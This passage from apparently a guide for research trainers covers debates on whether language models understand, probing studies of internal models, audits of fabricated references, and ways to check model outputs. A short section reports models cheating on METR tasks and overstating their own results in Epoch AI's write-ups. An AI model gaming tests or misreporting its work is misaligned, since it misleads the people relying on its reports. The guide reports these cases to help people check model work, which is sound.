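**Words may already refer to things when a model learns them.** *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) questions whether a model needs to learn the connection between words and what they refer to. It compares two cases. In one, ants at a picnic happen to walk in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message.

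The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has read one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, so his knowledge can't be what makes the name refer to the right man. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this view, called *externalism*, as the prevailing one in the philosophy of language.

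A model's training text has the same history. Whether the model's own words inherit it depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that borrowing a word requires intending to use it as others do, a condition that goes back to the externalist Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children use names successfully without being able to explain any such intention, but leave open whether models can have even a simple one. They also claim very little about understanding. A model's words might refer to Peano even if the model gets everything about him wrong.

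Trainers who call a model's sentence false are treating it as meaningful. The claim that Illingworth's article proved that poetry improves memory by 27 per cent can be false because it is about a real article. If the output were like the ants' tracks, it would be neither true nor false. This doesn't settle the dispute, because readers might be supplying the meaning themselves, but trainers who call the output both meaningless and often false should expect to be asked how it can be both.

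**Text may not be a model's only contact with the world.** Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate Harnad's problem for systems that calculate with vectors. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the kinds of grounding they distinguish: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. The dispute is mainly about referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it stands for. Software companies often use "grounded" in a different sense, to describe an answer that draws on retrieved documents.

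Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states could refer to things if they carry information about the world and training selected them because they carry it. Post-training might meet this condition, because people reward answers partly for correctness, which depends on the world. The model would not need a camera or a body. Many current models process images and run code, so the premise that they learn only from text no longer describes them well. A sceptic can reply that the model receives a photograph as a list of numbers, just as it receives text.

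*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats the question of whether models understand as secondary to where meaning arises when a person and a model exchange text. It also cites O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot show whether models take part in language as people do. That seems right for the dispute over grounding, since both sides can accept every observation about what models do. The dispute over internal models is different because researchers can look for them.

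### Looking for internal models

The standard example uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple program designed to read a property from a network's internal numbers, and it could identify which discs were on which squares. When they edited the numbers to change a disc, the network's next moves changed to match the edited board.

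This looks like an internal model of the board, but a probe can also pick up information that a network barely uses. Other researchers examined an Othello network and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover some positions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how such networks handle a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks a little further on a few labelled games. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give both sequences the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. Earlier training helped other types of network, but none scored above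 0.70.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct whole boards, it often got them wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

#### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also built a test around the history of physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In the law, the force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

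F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search found a different, wrong formula for each of five samples. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

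The result shows that excellent prediction does not guarantee a correct internal model, though transformers may still be able to learn one. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two.

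Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then probed the network for forces and the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives R², which is 1 when a probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Forces (Newton) | Ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

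The network represented forces when it was given two positions and ellipses when it was given a hundred. Its predictions were more accurate with a hundred, so the better predictor was further from Newton's theory. These were small networks trained only on orbits, and any current chatbot can state Newton's law. The experiments are useful in class because everybody knows what the right internal model would be.

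#### Maps, robots and rhymes

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar mixture in a model that Vafa and others trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model planned usable routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. It did badly when closures forced a diversion.

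Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, got a more encouraging result by training a model on short programs for steering a simulated robot. Early in training, the model produced random instructions. Halfway through, its programs were grammatical but did not work. About three-quarters of the way through, more than 90 per cent were correct. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal numbers. To check that the probe was not working these out by itself, Jin changed what the instructions meant and found that the probe could not adapt in the same way.

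In 2025, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues used the term *Potemkin understanding* for a related problem, in which a model explains a concept correctly but cannot use it. In one of their examples, a chatbot correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. People who can define a rhyme scheme can usually recognise one, so an examiner can test their understanding by asking for the definition. Models have since improved, but a good definition is still poor evidence that a model will apply the concept correctly.

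#### Reading an unspoken step

The strongest evidence from full-sized commercial models comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported that Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to produce each token, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. They used these patterns to list the words that a model was, in effect, ready to use at any point.

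One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8". In its middle layers, the pattern for "spider" was strong, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that each had an unstated step. Exchanging the step produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether this worked only because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the unstated step took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, so the model seems to have identified the animal first and then used it.

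Another experiment separates this kind of inference from fluent writing. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest patterns of this kind at each position. When they did this across many layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right, but its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging the mood of a text hardly changed. It still wrote fluently. When its predictions changed, they often suited a typical text of that sort but not the particular text it was given. This is probably the most useful finding in the section for a course on plausible text, because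 it shows that a model can lose much of its ability to draw inferences and still write well.

The method works best for concepts named by a single token, some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, and many of the exchanges failed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes internal patterns in whole sentences, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such descriptions can be invented. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that even when researchers have good evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, they can sometimes change how the model uses that concept by editing a different part.

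A class can try a simple version of these experiments in a web browser with *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which lets users drag part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another. If they move a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model places the Colosseum in Paris. A comparison with 61 non-experts did not show whether people learned more from PatchLens than from an existing tool, so PatchLens is better as a demonstration than as the core of a lesson.

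Together, these experiments rule out the simplest claims on both sides. Language models build and use internal models of some subjects, so they contain more than word statistics. But those internal models can be incomplete or badly wrong even when the output looks excellent. The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that the internal models are hypotheses about parts of the world and work alongside shallower shortcuts.

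### What the mathematical proofs show

The proofs of 2026 are the best evidence for competence. In November, Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After computer checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have been repeating a proof from its training text, because there wasn't one. A trainer who says that models can only recombine what people have written will have to define "recombine" broadly enough to include the work of most mathematicians.

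Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, though, because a computer can reject faulty proofs, so a model can fail many times without harm before it succeeds. Google's AlphaProof generated new attempts at Olympiad problems until the checker accepted one. A historian who asks a model to summarise an archive has no such checker and gets only one attempt. Competence in the sense above also has to extend across varied tasks, and a proof is evidence about only one kind of task.

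The proofs do not help settle the dispute over grounding, because human mathematicians cannot touch a prime number either and also know the subject largely through symbols and their relations. Piantadosi and Hill could take the proofs as a sign that relations are enough for understanding. Bender and Koller could answer that mathematics is the one subject in which much can be learned from form, so the proofs are not evidence that a model understands words for physical things, such as "coconut".

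### Two inferences that fail

A pocket calculator is reliable without understanding anything, so a lack of understanding would not by itself make a language model unreliable. Radboud rejects comparisons with calculators on the grounds that a language model's output is random and its tasks have no well-defined limits. Those differences are real, and they are better reasons for caution than a lack of understanding.

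Randomness isn't enough either, although Edinburgh's explanation relies on probability. Computers often test whether a large number is prime by a method that makes random choices. Each round has at most a one in four chance of missing a non-prime. After 20 independent rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or less than one in a trillion. The method is very reliable even though it is probabilistic and understands nothing.

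A weak explanation can also lead to bad advice. Edinburgh suggests lowering the temperature to get more "factual" output, but a lower temperature only makes answers more repeatable.

A model's being capable doesn't mean that what it says is true, though it becomes more tempting to think so as models improve. Even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience gives many wrong answers, and the lower bound on hallucination from Kalai and colleagues applies to any calibrated model, whatever it understands. A model that is good at proofs can't work out a stranger's birthday any more than a brilliant mathematician can.

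If understanding came in degrees and researchers could measure it, the measurements might help them predict where a model will fail. The taxi model's faulty map explained its trouble with diversions, but finding this out took a long investigation of one small model. No researcher can do the same for a chatbot before using its answer.

### How to word it

A trainer needs two or three sentences that will survive a question from a philosopher and another from an engineer. These should do:

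"The model produces text from learned probabilities. Whether it understands that text depends partly on what you mean by 'understand', and experts disagree. Its claims need checking either way."

*Understanding Large Language Models* advises researchers to be careful about how they describe AI systems, and mentions a physics journal editorial that recommends editing out humanlike descriptions. This is good advice for phrases such as "the model believes", but flatly denying that a model understands requires the same care, because that is also a claim about what goes on inside the system.

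| Common statement | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't understand anything." | Takes a side without saying in which sense | "Experts disagree about whether it understands, and they don't all mean the same thing." |
| "It's only statistics, so you can't trust it." | Some statistical methods are very reliable | "It can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one." |
| "It can't reason." | Conflicts with the spider experiment and the proofs | "It can solve some problems in several steps, and it can also go wrong at any of them." |
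| "It really knows your field." | Treats good answers as a guarantee of the next one | "It answers many questions in your field correctly. Check the ones you plan to use." |

Participants will sometimes ask what the trainer thinks. The trainer can answer, as long as they say which sense of "understand" they mean and give a reason. For example, they might say, "I doubt that it's grounded, because I'm not convinced that words can inherit their reference," which gives participants a position they can argue with.

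### A 20-minute debate

The motion is "This chatbot understands what a coconut is." Each participant gets a half-page handout on the octopus, Luke's text message, the spider experiment and the orbit experiment. If the class has already done the ten-minute diagnostic, the trainer can start by reading out a few anonymous answers to its question about understanding.

1. **Choose a meaning (3 minutes).** Everyone writes "yes" or "no" and finishes the sentence "By 'understands' I mean…". The trainer sorts a few answers on the board under grounding, internal model and competence. Some disagreements will disappear at this point, because the two people were answering different questions.
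2. **Argue (5 minutes).** In groups of four, two people argue for the motion and two against. The trainer gives each group one of the three senses, and nobody may switch to another. Each pair has to use at least one item from the handout.
3. **Swap sides (5 minutes).** Before making a new argument, each pair restates the best point that the other pair made, and the other pair says whether the restatement is fair.
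4. **Look for a test (4 minutes).** Each group names a result that would change somebody's mind. Groups with competence usually have the easiest job, and those with an internal model can propose something like the spider experiment. Groups with grounding may find that no result would do it, which tells them that they disagree about what meaning is.
5. **Decide what to do (3 minutes).** The trainer shows a chatbot's summary of a research article, including a precise percentage, and asks everyone what they would do before putting that figure in a grant proposal.

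Both sides should say they would open the article. If someone would skip it because they think the model understands the subject, or discard the summary unread because they think it doesn't, they have made one of the two faulty inferences, and the trainer can spend the last minute on it.

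## Teaching researchers to check what a model gives them

Opening the article is a good start, but what a researcher should do next depends on what the model produced. Comparing author lists can expose an invented reference, but it is no help with a faulty regression. A trainer can fit the whole procedure on one page:

| Output | External check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
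| Reference | Open the publisher's record and compare title, authors, year and venue | The cited work exists | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Summary | Read the methods and results beside it | The summary claims more than the source | Errors in the source itself |
| Factual claim | Find a record that does not come from the model | The claim agrees or conflicts with the record | Errors in the record |
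| Code and analysis | Run the code on data with a known answer | The program calculates correctly | Whether it answers the research question |
| Proof | Run it through a proof checker | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |

### How many published references are invented

Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, cleaned up the ones that were not found, and searched Google Scholar for those that remained.

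Some real works still had no match, because databases don't cover every local journal and software misreads some reference lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as hallucination. That share had been fairly stable until late 2022, before most researchers had a chatbot. This method gives a rate for a whole archive, but it can't identify which references are invented.

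| Archive | Contents | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for all of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, so participants should not expect a list with invented references to look suspicious.

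Moderators, reviewers and editors catch few of these errors. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check references, and an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented ones got past them. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central in The Lancet. They found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

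These figures are per paper, while Zhao and colleagues count per reference, and the two differ widely when converted to the same unit. Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026 and checked about 39 references per paper, which works out to roughly 1.5 fabrications per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references for the same archive a few months earlier.

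This is probably partly because Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, which invented references may often lack. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference, since paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) also invent them. A trainer can be confident that invented references have risen steeply, but should be cautious about the exact rate.

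Experts in language technology make the same mistake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences in that field. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

### The audit that found 17 per cent

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, an information systems researcher, reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the rest of the paper, İlter re-examined the data. İlter withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), reporting that only 13 of the 9,012 checkable references in the same papers, or 0.14 per cent, were fabricated.

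The original audit had read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF can remove spaces, so a DOI, the permanent identifier of an article, was sometimes joined to the web address after it. The program looked up the combined string, found nothing and recorded the DOI as hallucinated. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted no references from 16 of the papers.

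The program had labelled 939 citations as phantoms. İlter traced 652 of them to real works that a second program could verify, and found no fabrications among the rest. Nine of the 13 actual fabrications were in papers that the original program had failed to read.

For the new audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files and recorded "not found" separately from "not checked". The audit covers only one topic over about four months, and no second person independently checked the verdicts.

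The baseline of references from before 2023 gives Zhao and colleagues some protection against this kind of mistake. If their software garbled references at a constant rate, it garbled the earlier ones too, and comparing against the baseline removes the effect. An individual researcher has no baseline, so someone who searches once, finds nothing and accuses a colleague of inventing a source may be repeating İlter's original error.

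Databases also contain errors. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 apparent mismatches in references from computing education papers. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the digital library's copy of it was wrong.

### A reference made from real parts

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were chimeric references, assembled from parts of real publications. One cites a paper that Madaan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, on Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own output. The reference gives the paper's correct arXiv number but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists authors who did not write it.

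A class can go through the usual checks one at a time:

1. *Identifier.* The arXiv number opens a real paper about Self-Refine. A program that asks only whether the number leads somewhere will pass the reference.
2. *Title.* A search finds a paper with nearly the same title. Checking programs have to tolerate small differences, because authors shorten titles and rename preprints, so they may treat the extra words as harmless.
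3. *Authors.* The names do not match those on the paper, which exposes the reference.

Comparing authors works only if the search finds the real paper. Another chimeric reference in İlter's audit has the real acronym REPE, but the rest of the title is different, and it lists three authors instead of six and a different conference. Its DOI begins with the right prefix for that conference. For five of the nine chimeric references, the automatic title search didn't find the real work, so there was no author list to compare. İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine, and somebody had to read the entries to find the others.

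### Why most warnings from a citation detector can be false

Several free programs now check reference lists automatically. The chance that a reference they flag is actually fabricated depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of references are fabricated, which is close to the arXiv figure, and that a program flags 90 per cent of the fabricated references (its *sensitivity*) and passes 99 per cent of the real ones (its *specificity*).

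Out of 10,000 references, 40 are fabricated and the detector flags 36 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,960 real ones, which is 99.6 on average:

Share of flags that are right = 36 / (36 + 99.6) = 0.265

Only about 26 per cent of the references the detector flags are fabricated, although it sounds very accurate. The references it passes are nearly all real, with about four in 9,864 fabricated.

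The programs available now are much less specific than this. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Program | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
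| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the correct references. If it performed like this on ordinary arXiv papers, fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to a fabrication. That estimate is rough, because the test covered only three documents and the 33 problems included wrong DOIs and venues as well as invented works.

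Several flags in the same paper are much stronger evidence of an invented reference than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged references in 2,950 papers, and their manual checks confirmed an invented reference in 295. They found one in about 5 per cent of papers with a single flag, 61 per cent of those with four flags, and all ten papers with nine or more.

### Checking a reference by hand

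A researcher can do the following with or without a detector:

1. **Open the record on the publisher's or archive's own site.** An entry in Google Scholar is not enough. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that exist only because other papers cite them.
2. **Compare the title, every listed author, the year, the venue and the identifier.** A famous name is no reassurance. When the authors in an invented reference were real people, they had published 69 per cent more papers than the authors of comparable real references.
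3. **Find the passage that supports the claim and note the page.** A researcher who can't get hold of the full text should say so or cite something else.
4. **Check again after the last edit.** Topaz had verified every reference in a commentary that he was polishing with a chatbot, and a journal editor still found one that did not exist. As he explains in 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), an interview in Chinese, the chatbot had inserted it without his noticing.

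Step 3 takes the most time, and detectors do not do it. It matters even when the model's answer is right. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can judge a medical hypothesis correctly and still cite invented evidence for it. In that study, only 11 to 58 per cent of the papers cited by each model were valid.

If a work doesn't turn up, the researcher should record where they looked and ask a librarian before calling it fabricated.

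### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can be wrong without containing a single invented fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- It drops the quantity or the group, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
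- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

In one trial, weekly dulaglutide at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

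DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so much less often, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how broadly they generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

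Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent compared with 0.7. This gives some support to the University of Edinburgh's advice to lower the temperature, at least for summaries.

A generalisation can be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the ones they found. Of the original abstracts, 54 per cent already contained a generalisation. The models they tested also date from 2023 to early 2025.

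*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports that newer models still overstate results. The study took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already answered them. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it tended to overstate what related papers had established. All six leading systems showed a gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

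Zyskind also found that the models identified most of the overstatements when they checked each cited paper's full text separately. Building the answer from those checks and the model's own judgement raised GPT-6-Astra's plain reporting from 8 to 95 per cent. This differs from asking a model whether it is sure, because the paper's text can contradict the original answer. A researcher can do the same by giving the model one paper and one claim at a time, then reading the passage it points to.

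Participants should also find out whether a tool summarised a paper from its full text or only from its abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, the model it tested judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. Many articles are behind a paywall, so a tool may have had access only to the abstract.

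Models do better with narrow questions. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models used a structured template to extract evidence from cancer papers. They rarely invented anything and more often left something out. The study's preprint (2026) reports that they were poor at finding contradictions within a paper, so a summary is unlikely to mention that a paper's results conflict with its conclusion.

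Omissions are hard to spot because the summary reads well without the missing words. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that literature tools should report how much they removed and whether the reader can recover it. Until tools do this, participants can write five questions next to the summary: who took part, how many, for how long, compared with what, and how large the effect was. They answer the questions from the article, then check which answers the summary left out or changed.

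### Facts and figures

A sentence often contains several facts, and a model can get some right and others wrong. For example, "Emmy Noether, who took her doctorate in 1907, published her theorem in 1918 while she had no paid post" contains two dates and a claim about her employment, and each needs checking. Participants tend to check the date that is easiest to find and then trust the whole sentence.

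The record should be as close as possible to the origin of the fact, such as the statistical office's table for an unemployment rate or the trial report for a side effect. Three websites with the same wrong figure may all have copied it from one place, and one of them may have got it from a chatbot. For numbers, participants should also compare the unit, the year and what any percentage is a percentage of, because a correct figure can still mislead if it describes a different population.

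### Code and analysis

Code that runs without an error may still give the wrong answer. Suppose a survey uses 999 to mark a missing age. Ninety-eight people answer, with an average age of 40, and two do not. A script that treats 999 as an age gives an average of (98 × 40 + 2 × 999) / 100, or about 59.2. Looking at the highest and lowest values would reveal the problem in seconds.

A more general check is to make up data with a known answer. If a researcher generates data in which each extra year of schooling adds two points to a test score, plus random noise, the script should return a figure close to two. Participants can also recalculate one number from the real data by another method. These checks catch faulty calculations, but they don't show whether schooling was the right thing to measure.

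Models can also pass a test without doing the task properly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR had doubts about both figures, but the gap is a good reason to read the code as well as the test results. It also helps to keep one test the model has not seen.

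A model's write-up needs its own check. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which describes how two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both write-ups overstated the results. A researcher can guard against this by tracing each number to a line of program output, and each word such as "substantial" or "robust" to the comparison it describes.

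Research can also be weak when the code behind it is competent. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, so the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Running the code would not have revealed the lack of progress, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

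### Proofs

A computer can do nearly all the checking of a mathematical proof. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, so mathematicians rely on Lean to check it. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people still had to confirm that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

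The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Suppose a Lean file made this claim only about zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so the claim would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about the Riemann hypothesis from it.

A specialist has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, which are far shorter than the proof. They should also check the list of axioms that Lean can print for any theorem, in case the proof relies on one it shouldn't.

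Most proofs researchers get from a chatbot are in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check until somebody translates it. Trying examples can refute a general claim but can't prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

### What search and cited answers change

Chatbots that search the web are less likely to invent whole references, because they have real titles in their input. They also provide links that the researcher can open. But Zhao and colleagues found no sign of the problem levelling off by the end of their data, even though search tools had spread.

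The answer can still claim more than the linked page supports, and the page may itself repeat somebody else's invented reference.

Links also can't show which papers the search missed. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four AI tools with a librarian's search. When prompted in ordinary language, the tools often returned too few papers and overlapped little with the librarian's list. Search terms joined by AND and OR produced more usable records, but repeating a search could still produce a different set. A researcher may therefore find that all 20 references are genuine and still have a poor basis for a literature review. To check coverage, they can run their own database search and see whether the tool found the papers any specialist would expect.

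### Deciding how much to check

Nobody can check everything thoroughly, and small random samples miss more than people tend to expect. Suppose that two of 40 references are wrong and a researcher checks ten at random. That is a 25 per cent spot check, the rule in one Lehigh University course. The chance of missing both errors is:

(30/40) × (29/39) = 0.56

The sample leaves out 30 of the 40 references, so the probability that it misses a particular wrong one is 30/40. If it does, 29 of the other 39 references are also outside the sample.

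| References checked | Chance of missing both errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 40 | 0% |

If ten of the 40 references were wrong, a sample of ten would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. A spot check can therefore show that a tool is doing a task badly, but it can't rule out one or two errors in a list. If the sample contains even one error, the researcher should check the rest.

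For an individual item, the decision depends on how likely an error is and how much it would cost. Let p be the probability of an error, d the chance that the check would find it, L the loss if it stays in and c the cost of checking. The check is worth doing when:

p × d × L > c

The example below uses invented figures, with losses and costs in minutes of work:

| Item | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Check? |
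|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reference exists | 0.004 | 0.95 | 600 | 2.3 | 1 | Yes |
| Summary behind a passing remark, full reading | 0.20 | 0.90 | 60 | 10.8 | 30 | No |
| The same summary, results section only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 60 | 7.2 | 5 | Yes |
| Summary behind a grant proposal's main argument, full reading | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1,200 | 216 | 30 | Yes |

Invented references are rare, but looking one up takes so little time that a researcher should check them all. When an article is cited only for a passing remark, reading all of it takes more time than it saves, but the results section is worth checking. If even that takes too long, the researcher can leave the remark out.

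Published error rates are a poor guide to p because they come from other people's questions. Researchers can instead record each of their own checks and its result for a month. Even after 50 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, so a short run of good answers is a weak reason to stop checking.

People tend to underestimate L because others bear part of the loss. Topaz's team found more fabricated references in review articles than in other papers, and clinical guidelines draw on reviews. Errors also stay in print. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a paper that credited one of the site's co-founders with an article that does not exist.

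Authors can also be harmed directly. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, said in 林's *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026) that the Lancet journals will reject a paper over inappropriate hallucinated references, even after accepting it.

Some errors, such as a script that crashes or a chart with its axes swapped, are easy to notice before they do much harm. But a script that silently drops a tenth of the patients still produces a normal-looking chart, so a researcher with half an hour for checking should spend it on the rule for excluding patients.

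## Building the course

Participants can read about all these checks in half an hour and never carry one out. They need to practise on material that can mislead them, so the easiest way to plan a course is to start with what they should be able to do by the end.

### Outcomes a participant can demonstrate

Many courses aim for participants to "understand the limitations of AI", which no trainer can observe. The University of Southampton's *Large Language Models* (2026), a lesson in an online course for researchers, aims more precisely for participants to be able to define hallucination, context window and *knowledge cutoff* (the date at which a model's training text ends). A trainer can test whether participants know these definitions, but someone who defines hallucination correctly may still fail to notice one.

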